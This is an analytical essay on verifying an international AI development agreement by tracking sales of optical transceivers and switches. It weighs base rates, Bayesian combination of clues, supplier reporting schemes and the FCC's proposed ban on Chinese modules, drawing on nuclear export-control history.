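Separative work units (SWU), the measure of enrichment effort, depend on the amount of material and on how much the plant has changed its enrichment, so the same number of units can describe a lot of reactor fuel or a little bomb material. The formula is

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where $P$, $W$ and $F$ are the kilograms of product, waste and natural uranium feed, and each $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material.

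About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for one weapon. If the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, the formula gives about 5,400 units of separative work, and the plant uses 6 tons of natural uranium. If it leaves 0.4 percent, it needs only about 4,700 units but 8 tons of natural uranium. Whitaker's rule of thumb, 5,000 units, lies between the two.

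Whitaker's figures imply a plant of roughly 400 to 1,000 centrifuges. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge produces a little under 1 separative work unit a year, so a plant using IR-1s would need more than 5,000 of them.

The number of converters a plant needs depends on its wiring. If every centrifuge has its own small drive, 1,000 centrifuges need 1,000 converters, the number the trading firm in the earlier example ordered. A builder can instead run a block of centrifuges from one large converter, as Pakistan presumably meant to do with Emerson's converters. With one converter for every 164 centrifuges, the size of Iran's standard cascade, the same plant needs only seven.

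No reliable market figure exists for converters above 600 Hz, because customs codes group them with phone chargers and it is unclear whether software-locked drives count. Analysts therefore cannot say what share of the market 1,000 converters would be. The share would be 1 percent if the world bought 100,000 a year and 0.1 percent if it bought a million, but both totals are guesses.

### Modules for 100,000 chips

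The market figures for optical transceivers are much better. In the two-layer design described earlier, 128-port switches can connect at most 8,192 chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips needs a third layer. If all the chips can send at full speed at once, each layer adds one link per chip. Each fiber link takes two transceivers, so three layers need six transceivers per chip.

Most builders would use fewer modules. Using copper cable between the chips and the first switches reduces the number to four per chip. Google's clusters of its own Ironwood chips use copper for short distances and optics between racks, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Older chips with 400 Gb/s connections also need fewer fast modules, because one 800 Gb/s module at a switch can serve two of their links. Each of these chips needs 2.5 fast modules, plus a slower one at the chip's end.

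TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) estimates world shipments of modules running at 800 Gb/s or faster at 24 million for 2025 and forecasts nearly 63 million for 2026.

| Network design | Modules of 800 Gb/s per chip | Modules for 100,000 chips | Share of 2025 shipments | Share of 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s per chip, all fiber | 6 | 600,000 | 2.5 percent | 1.0 percent |
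| 800 Gb/s per chip, copper to the first switch | 4 | 400,000 | 1.7 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 400 Gb/s per chip, all fiber | 2.5 | 250,000 | 1.0 percent | 0.4 percent |

Later counts suggest that the forecast is about right. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reports that almost 20 million modules of 400 Gb/s or faster shipped in the first quarter of 2026, most of them 800 Gb/s. The firm expected shipments of 800 Gb/s modules to more than double over the year, and those of 1,600 Gb/s modules to pass 10 million. Its *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) implies that about 21 million 800 Gb/s modules shipped in 2025, so the 2026 total for the two speeds should be above 50 million.

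A hidden cluster of fixed size would make up a smaller share of the market every year. Innolight, the largest maker, plans to add capacity for about 50 million high-end modules a year over the next three years, according to TrendForce. If that were added to the 63 million, 600,000 modules would be about half a percent of the total.

A cluster that takes 1 percent of shipments is too small to show up in market statistics, because market forecasts are off by far more than that. But the base rate depends on how many other buyers place orders that look like the cluster's, not on the cluster's share of shipments, and few companies buy 600,000 fast modules.

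### Matching purchases to declared sites

In the first example, all 5,000 innocent buyers were equally suspect, but in the real market a few well-known companies buy most of the gear. Innolight's top five customers bring in 75 percent of its revenue, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026). The market was already concentrated in 2018, when Alibaba, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft bought more than 65 percent of the Ethernet transceivers sold for the largest data centers, according to Converge Digest's *Top 5 cloud companies account for 65%*.

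These companies would have to declare their large data centers under an AI agreement. Manufacturers would report deliveries, inspectors would count the modules installed at declared sites, and analysts would subtract that count from the deliveries and investigate only the remainder. If declared sites accounted for 80 percent of the 63 million modules, the hidden cluster's 600,000 would be about 5 percent of the remainder. If they accounted for 95 percent, the cluster's share would be 19 percent. If only 20 of the remaining buyers ordered modules by the hundred thousand, an alarm would be about as trustworthy as the one about the specialized part.

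A rough version of this already exists for AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an analysis in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI worked from the outside, using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and cloud companies' spending figures, so compulsory sales reports should give a better record of ownership.

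However, it is much easier to trace chips to an owner than to a building. The large facilities that Epoch AI located hold only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

The subtraction is also sensitive to small counting errors because the declared part is so large. A 2 percent miscount of 50 million installed modules would be an error of a million modules, more than the whole hidden cluster. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at plants that process tons of material, where a small measurement error can exceed the amount needed for a bomb.

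Resellers add to the error. Transceiver makers sell to equipment manufacturers as well as to cloud and telephone companies, according to *Industry Overview*, a chapter of a draft Hong Kong share prospectus with data from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. A module may go to a switch maker, ship with a switch and pass through a distributor before anyone uses it. Each of these sales needs a report. Cloud companies are also going from two or three optics suppliers to between five and seven, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* (2026), so analysts would need more sellers' records to check one buyer. Paired notices like those in the plan for monitoring Iraq's imports would expose a reseller that named a false customer, provided the customer kept honest records.

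Stockpiles are a harder problem, and the present shortage encourages them. LightCounting, another market research firm, reports duplicate orders across the industry for nearly every component and expects surplus stock to build up once demand weakens, according to C114's *LightCounting：预计2026年以太网光模块市场增长73%* (2026). At a trade fair in Shenzhen in September 2026, suppliers told a reporter that orders for some products ran into 2027 and that some customers were reserving capacity even further ahead, according to 李's *直击光博会* (2026). TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google and Meta are reserving the output of laser makers.

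Analysts can avoid counting duplicate orders by counting deliveries instead. Real surplus is harder to handle, because the modules exist but match no site. Cloud companies, for example, had built up too many 100 Gb/s modules by the end of 2018. A company that bought 10 million modules a year and kept a tenth in storage would have a million spare, and could quietly send 600,000 of them to a hidden site. Inspectors would have to visit its warehouses regularly and check serial numbers.

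A company could also explain extra purchases as replacement parts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes optical failures as arguably the most severe reliability problem in a training cluster. Staff often fix them without a new part, by unplugging a transceiver and putting it back or by cleaning a fiber. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions of all kinds in 54 days. If a company with 10 million installed modules replaced 3 percent of them a year (an assumed rate), it would buy 300,000 spares, half of what the hidden cluster needs. It would help to require the company to hand in each failed module before counting the new one as a replacement. The hidden cluster would also need spares, but at the same rate only 18,000 a year, too few to notice.

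An outsider could instead buy slowly. If 20 front companies split a purchase of 600,000 modules over three years, each would buy 10,000 a year, enough for a network of about 1,700 chips. A data center of that size would use about 2 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, so 20 more would hardly stand out, and an agreement might not require such small sites to be declared at all. Analysts could catch this only by adding up purchases over several years and finding out who owned the 20 companies. The drawback for the buyer is that the first modules would be a generation old by the time the last arrived, though they would still work.

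Matching therefore works best against a newcomer who needs a large network quickly, and worst against the giant buyers, whose ordinary stock and spares could supply a whole cluster. This is a serious gap because those companies are also the most likely to have the engineers and chips for a forbidden training run.

### Adding chips, power and cooling

A centrifuge plant uses too little power to stand out, but a cluster cannot hide its consumption so easily. Teague and colleagues put the demand of 100,000 H100 chips at about 150 MW, counting the servers and switches. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them, mainly by their cooling equipment. It is tempting to add all these clues together, and Bayes' rule shows how. Written in odds, for two clues $E_1$ and $E_2$ and a hidden cluster $H$, it becomes

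$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\bar H\mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \bar H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\bar H)}$$

where $\bar H$ means that the site is innocent. Each fraction after the first is a likelihood ratio: how many times more common the clue is at a hidden cluster than at an innocent site. The last fraction is easy to get wrong. It compares only sites that have already shown the first clue.

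The next table starts from the same odds as for the common part, 1 to 5,000, and gives a network alarm a ratio of 90 (90 percent divided by 1 percent). All the ratios are assumptions. The middle column assumes the clues are independent of each other.

| Clue | Ratio if the clues were independent | Ratio given the clues above it |
|---|---|---|
| Large order for network gear | 90 | 90 |
| Large order for AI chips | 10 | 3 |
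| Heavy power use | 10 | 1.1 |
| Heavy cooling | 10 | 1 |
| All four together | 90,000 | About 300 |
| Chance of a hidden cluster | 95 percent | 6 percent |

The two columns differ so much because an innocent company that buys a lot of network gear is nearly always equipping a data center, and large data centers use a lot of power. Once analysts know about the order, they learn little more from the electricity bill. The cooling adds nothing, since practically all the power a computer uses turns into heat. The chips help somewhat more, because they distinguish AI clusters from ordinary cloud services, but lawful AI companies buy them too. Treating these signs as independent would be similar to the mistake American analysts made when they counted Iraq's tubes, magnets and machine tools as separate signs of a nuclear program, although its rocket and missile industry could use them all.

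Combining clues helps much more when they rule out different kinds of innocent site. Power and cooling alone cannot distinguish an AI cluster from a cryptocurrency mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American mines, some using up to 500 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who also mention smelters, paper mills and chemical plants as steady, heavy users of power. None of these needs thousands of fast switches and transceivers, so an order for such equipment is strong evidence that a site is not one of them.

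Suppose satellites and utility records turn up 101 buildings using 150 MW each: one hidden cluster, 60 mines and factories, and 40 cloud data centers. The hidden cluster and each cloud data center have a 90 percent chance of appearing in records of large network orders, while each mine or factory has a 1 percent chance. Of the 40 cloud data centers, 38 have been declared. These figures are all assumed.

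| Evidence beyond the power use | Chance that a remaining building is the hidden cluster |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 percent |
| Network orders only | 2.4 percent |
| Declarations only | 1.6 percent |
| Both | 27 percent |

Network orders alone leave cloud data centers on the list, and declarations alone leave mines and factories. Using both removes nearly all the ordinary buildings. Network purchases are probably most useful when analysts already find a building odd and want to check whether anyone bought a fast network for it. They would still need to connect the order to the building, and an order that went through resellers might not lead to an owner or an address.

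Koopmanschap and Barten write that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. That is true if inspectors follow up an alarm from any one method, but doing so also adds false alarms. If two independent methods each find half of all hidden sites and wrongly flag 1 percent of 5,000 innocent ones, following up every alarm from either method finds 75 percent of the hidden sites but produces about 100 false alarms. Following up only the sites that both methods flag finds just 25 percent of the hidden sites but produces, on average, one false alarm in every two such searches.

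The 75 percent figure also depends on the methods failing for unrelated reasons. A government that builds its cluster inside a mountain with its own power station would evade both satellites and utility records, and it probably also has a state company to buy the switches. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even using every method cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

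## Who makes network gear and who would report its sale

Matching deliveries to declared data centers works only if manufacturers report their sales and someone other than the suspect checks the reports. This was seldom a problem in the nuclear trade because suppliers and suspects were usually in different countries. In Choi and Yang's count, most refused exports were bound for four countries outside the NSG. An official in Bonn or London who stopped such a sale cost a local company some business but did not expose their own government's secrets.

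An AI agreement would lack that separation between supplier countries and monitored countries, because the United States and China would be its most important parties and their companies make most of the world's network gear. A Chinese transceiver maker required to report suspicious customers might have to report its own government.

### The makers and their home countries

Chinese companies make nearly two thirds of the world's optical transceivers by number, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. They also take about 60 percent of the revenue from the types used for data communication, according to *What Washington risks by tightening tech curbs on China?* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that also relies on Counterpoint. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, puts the Chinese share at 56 percent. These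 estimates probably measure slightly different things. LightCounting ranks seven Chinese companies among the ten largest makers.

The picture changes with the parts that go into a transceiver, and with switches.

| Part | Main makers and their home countries |
|---|---|
| Transceiver modules | Innolight and Eoptolink (China); Coherent and Lumentum (United States) |
| Signal-processing chips inside the modules | Broadcom and Marvell (United States) |
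| Lasers | Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom (United States); Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric (Japan) |
| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell (United States), mostly fabricated in Taiwan; Huawei (China) |
| Complete switches | Arista, Cisco and Nvidia (United States); Celestica (Canada); Accton (Taiwan); Huawei and H3C (China) |

China is stronger at assembling optical modules than at making their components. Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, reports that Chinese makers still depend on foreign suppliers for some of the more advanced optical components. The American and Japanese companies that supply these components therefore have some idea of how many modules Chinese factories can build, at least until Chinese suppliers catch up.

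Some companies also make equipment outside their home countries. The Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink both have factories in Thailand, so a module they sell to an American data center may never pass through Chinese customs. A reporting rule would have to specify whether the Thai or the Chinese government must collect the record.

### An American ban on Chinese transceivers

The US government is considering a control on transceivers, but its purpose is to keep Chinese ones out of the country. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models. Officials fear that Beijing could use them to steal data, install malware or disrupt American data centers.

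The FCC already has a suitable tool, a blacklist called the Covered List. The FCC (2026) describes the listed equipment as posing "an unacceptable risk" to national security. Once equipment is listed, the agency stops approving new models. Companies can keep selling models it has already approved, and the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can grant exceptions, according to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Covered List to Include Foreign-Manufactured Consumer Routers*. The FCC added foreign-made routers in March 2026, then robots and power inverters in July. Power inverters are related to the frequency converters on the nuclear lists.

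The July entries depend on where a product is made, not on which company makes it, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in its summary, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The same rule for transceivers would also affect American makers, because they assemble many of their modules in Asia.

Officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council met Microsoft and a handful of other firms within weeks of the August report, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), which carries a Reuters story from November. The cloud companies argued that a ban would slow construction and make the United States lose its lead over China. Microsoft has 35 American data centers under construction and 134 more planned. The Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying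 group, had already asked the FCC in August to leave transceivers off the list. Coherent and Lumentum make competing products but cannot produce enough to replace the Chinese supply, according to a Foundation for American Innovation report that the story cites. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, expected higher costs for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

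These companies have an obvious interest in cheap modules, but one of their arguments is directly relevant to verification. John Miller, the lobbying group's general counsel, said that many cloud companies had already bought their AI chips, and that the chips could sit unused until transceivers arrived to connect them. A developer with a hidden stockpile of chips could also be unable to use them until it got transceivers.

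The House committee on China wants the FCC to go ahead and points out that the Pentagon has listed Innolight as a Chinese military company. Lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill in September to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive government systems. The Chinese embassy accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

The ban had not taken effect by early December 2026. When the first report appeared, Innolight said that no FCC document existed, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). Kwon reports that the FCC separately tightened its equipment rules in September but left transceivers out. In November the FCC was still working on the ban and had not commented on it publicly.

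One option under consideration is to bar only Chinese modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) or more. Factories are not expected to produce these in quantity until 2028, and data centers will not install them widely until 2029. The ban would give American makers time to expand and would not affect current orders. But for a while buyers could easily get around it by using two 1.6 Tb/s modules instead.

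The NSG restricts exports because it distrusts the buyer, whereas the FCC would restrict imports because it distrusts the seller. The FCC approves a model once, and thousands of customers can then buy it, so its files show which models it allows on the market but not who bought 20,000 units. According to Li (2026), in *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*, the agency's emerging rules look into a product's chips, firmware, design ownership and place of production. That could help trace where modules come from, but not where they went.

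### What the verification proposals do with supplier records

Researchers who propose ways to check an AI agreement give supplier records a small role, and the records they have in mind are nearly always about chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and sorted their measures into categories. The table shows how many of the eight include each of several measures.

| Measure | Proposals, out of eight |
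|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Limits on the speed or delay of connections | 5 |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 |
| Financial intelligence | 2 |
| Detection of illegal chip trade | 2 |

The comparison has no category for purchases of network gear. Five proposals concern the network, but they would limit how fast chips at known sites can communicate. Koopmanschap and Barten mention sales records only as one of several kinds of information that might help locate a facility.

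There is good reason to prefer tracking chips, since a few companies control their production. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips and dominates the packaging they need. Three companies make the specialized memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could monitor these few sites and, in the worst case, stop production. No one has comparable control over transceivers, which factories in several countries assemble by the tens of millions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, also favors tracking chips.

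If chip tracking worked perfectly from the first day, inspectors would have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement. Network records would matter most in the agreement's early years, when those older chips need new connections, and less as limits on cluster size tightened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which can be joined with copper cables and a single switch, an order too small for any supplier to notice.

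*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives trade data a larger role than most proposals do. It suggests that governments watch customs records for a surge in imports of AI chips "or other critical components" that far exceeds what a region's declared facilities need. Banks would flag large purchases of specialized hardware, and analysts would compare the bank and customs records. An advantage is that a government can begin without the suspect's permission.

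Wasil and colleagues' claim that such a surge would indicate a violation is too strong for network gear, because cloud companies, resellers and stockpilers cause surges all the time, and customs codes are too coarse to separate a fast transceiver from a slow one. They also note that local manufacture avoids customs records, and this is easier with transceivers than with chips. A module that a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese data center doesn't cross a border, so it doesn't appear in customs records.

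Arms export controls are more useful as a precedent for following up on a sale. Under its Blue Lantern program, the US State Department checks some arms exports before it grants a license, between the license and the shipment, and after the goods arrive. The last check is the one missing from the NSG's dual-use guidelines.

Wasil and colleagues also suggest that the built-in software of AI chips and networking cards could raise an alarm when too many chips are connected. They cite as precedent a line of Nvidia graphics cards that could detect cryptocurrency mining and slow it down. But in 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and miners later found ways around it on others. Frequency converters with limits that can be unlocked have the same weakness.

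Baker treats monitoring purchases as mainly a job for intelligence agencies. The known methods in the nuclear cases are informants, intercepted shipments, intelligence sharing and, in Iran's case, compulsory reports of purchases. Baker describes the sharing as informal and inconsistent. If an AI agreement relied on it, governments would readily share tips about a rival's clusters but hardly any about an ally's.

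Baker and colleagues build their system on six main layers and use supplier information as a supplement. Two layers rely on devices that inspectors attach to AI chips, one of which reads the traffic between the chips. A third uses security features inside the chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to expose a violation by itself. Supplier records could hardly do that, since inspectors can't tell from an order for modules what the chips compute.

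*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes closest to proposing an NSG for chips. It calls for governments to license exports of advanced AI chips and to know where the chips are, much as they guard fissile material, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. For rivalry between great powers, it relies instead on the threat of sabotage. This division matches the nuclear history well, since supplier controls were always aimed at outsiders.

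None of this explains how the United States and China would check each other's suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address that question, and they assume that each government carries out the rules honestly at home.

### A reporting scheme from nuclear parts

A scheme for tracking network gear could still borrow four nuclear practices. The version sketched below, which no government has proposed, assumes that the parties set up a joint office to receive the records, as the UN did for Iraq.

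| Part | Nuclear model | Version for network gear |
|---|---|---|
| License | NSG dual-use license, for exports only | Advance notice of every large sale, at home or abroad, with serial numbers and a delivery address |
| Tip | Voluntary reports by companies | Duty to report odd inquiries, including those that end without a sale |
| Matching notices | Import monitoring in Iraq | Separate reports from the seller, the buyer and the makers of key components |
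| Inspection | Visits under the Additional Protocol | Counts of modules at delivery addresses, and visits to other sites on request |

Requiring advance notice of large sales would be more practical than requiring licenses, because a market of tens of millions of modules would overwhelm any licensing office. A large sale could mean 2,000 or more 800 Gb/s modules to one customer in a year. In a two-layer network, 2,000 modules are enough for about 500 chips if every link is fiber, or about 1,000 if copper connects the chips to the first switches. The notices would also have to cover 400 Gb/s modules, because buyers could otherwise substitute them. A lower threshold would catch smaller networks but would also cover thousands of harmless buyers.

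Reports would have to arrive faster than those under the Additional Protocol, which can take five months. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months, so training could start before such a report arrived. Manufacturers could report monthly because they already record serial numbers for warranties.

The joint office would hold a nearly complete list of who was buying what, which companies would regard as a commercial secret. NSG members withhold their refusal notices from the IAEA over similar worries. The office could reduce the problem by checking whether reports match and opening a customer's file only when they do not. The parties would still have to trust the office's security, because a thief who got into its files would learn a great deal about every AI company's plans.

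Even false reports would be of some use. Baker argues that a state that has to lie in detail in its nuclear declarations gives inspectors more claims they can disprove. Similarly, if a company reported 40,000 modules at a certain address, inspectors could visit and check.

### A buyer in a country that makes no network gear

A government with no transceiver industry that secretly planned a cluster of 100,000 chips would have to order up to 600,000 transceiver modules from abroad. The reporting scheme works best in this case, which resembles Libya's position.

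The manufacturer files a notice with a delivery address. If the buyer's country is a party to the agreement, its government must also file a notice, so it either admits the purchase or leaves the manufacturer's notice unmatched. If the country is not a party, the joint office still has the manufacturer's notice. A visit to the address after delivery, like a Blue Lantern check, would show whether the modules are there. The manufacturer could make that visit a condition of sale even where inspectors have no right of entry.

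Front companies and unreported resales through third countries would remain a problem. Vendors could still notice a diversion after the sale, because switch owners usually want software updates and repairs. For example, a vendor may get a support request from one country for a switch it sold to a hospital in another. A careful operator would avoid this by going without support, which would make its network somewhat less reliable.

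This depends on both the United States and China taking part. If Chinese companies make two thirds of the 63 million fast modules forecast for 2026, they will make about 42 million and everyone else about 21 million. The hidden cluster needs 0.6 million, so it could buy them all from whichever side did not report its sales.

The United States and China might well cooperate this far. The Soviet Union was one of the seven countries that founded the NSG during the Cold War, because neither superpower wanted other countries to have the bomb. The United States and China could have the same interest in stopping a third country's secret AI project, though each would dislike showing the other its customer lists.

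### A state with its own makers

If the hidden cluster belongs to a state that makes its own modules, the scheme loses most of its effectiveness. At 42 million modules a year, Chinese companies would produce 600,000 in just over five days. With packaging that takes up ten times their own volume, these would fill about three large shipping containers. Trucks could carry them from a factory to a hidden site without a customs declaration or a foreign seller.

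China already dominates the transceiver market, whereas Iran needed many years to learn to make its own rotors. If a Chinese company sold transceivers to a Chinese buyer, the matching notices of the sale would both come from people who answer to the same government. In Iraq's case, the supplier's government had no reason to protect the buyer.

Component makers could supply a partly independent record. Most fast modules contain one signal-processing chip, and American companies sell most of those chips. If they reported delivering 42 million chips to Chinese factories and the factories reported making only 41.4 million modules, the joint office could ask about the difference. The factories could then say the extra chips went into faulty modules. A 2 percent loss would account for 840,000 chips, more than the whole hidden cluster needs. Some newer modules leave out the signal-processing chip,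 and a government planning to cheat would encourage its own industry to make the chips that other modules still need.

Serial numbers offer a more precise check. Statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks, and inspectors could do the same with modules at declared data centers. If a maker numbers its modules from 1 upward, and the highest number in a random sample of $k$ is $m$, the total output is roughly

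$$N \approx m\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

If a maker produces 20 million modules, the serial numbers on a sample of 1,000 typically give an estimate of total output that is off by about 20,000. That is accurate enough to expose a maker that left 600,000 modules out of its reports but numbered them in the same series as the rest. The method fails if the factory numbers the secret batch separately, so it works well when a company decides to cheat late or a manager was never told, but poorly against a state that has planned ahead.

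Inspectors at the factory would do better. Baker describes how the United States and the Soviet Union stationed 30 monitors outside a few missile plants in each other's territory, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. A transceiver, unlike a missile, fits in a pocket, so monitors would have to be inside, counting modules at the final test station, where every one has to be plugged in. Transceiver factories are commercial sites with trade secrets, and the inspectors would come from a rival power. Governments accepted something comparable for missiles after decades of arms control, but there is no sign that either government would accept it now for plug-in modules.

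### A company inside an exporting state

The last case is a private company that builds a forbidden cluster in its own country, against its government's wishes. An NSG license would not apply, because the group's rules cover only exports. The scheme would need a national law requiring makers to report domestic sales. American regulators have drafted something similar, a rule on large clusters that was later withdrawn.

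Unlike an international inspector, an honest government can demand invoices and bank records, question employees under oath and send officials to a warehouse the same day. It can also offer rewards to the technicians who install the equipment. A small company that ordered a large network would have trouble explaining the purchase.

The largest companies are harder to check because some of their equipment is never sold in the ordinary sense. Nvidia makes switches as well as AI chips and could equip its own cluster from stock. Google designs many of its own switches and has contractors build them. A duty to report sales would miss the switches Nvidia kept for itself and perhaps those built for Google, so the duty would have to begin when a module or switch leaves the production line.

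If the government secretly approved of the project, foreign governments would again be dealing with a state that has its own makers. If the company were American, though, they could also learn about the project from Chinese suppliers. American clusters use large numbers of Chinese modules, so a hidden cluster would probably show up in the sales records of Innolight or Eoptolink, where Beijing could find it. American component makers have less detailed information about the Chinese market. Each country can see part of the other's purchases because they still trade. Beijing would gradually lose this information if America banned new Chinese modules, and Washington would lose it if China succeeded in making its own lasers and signal-processing chips.
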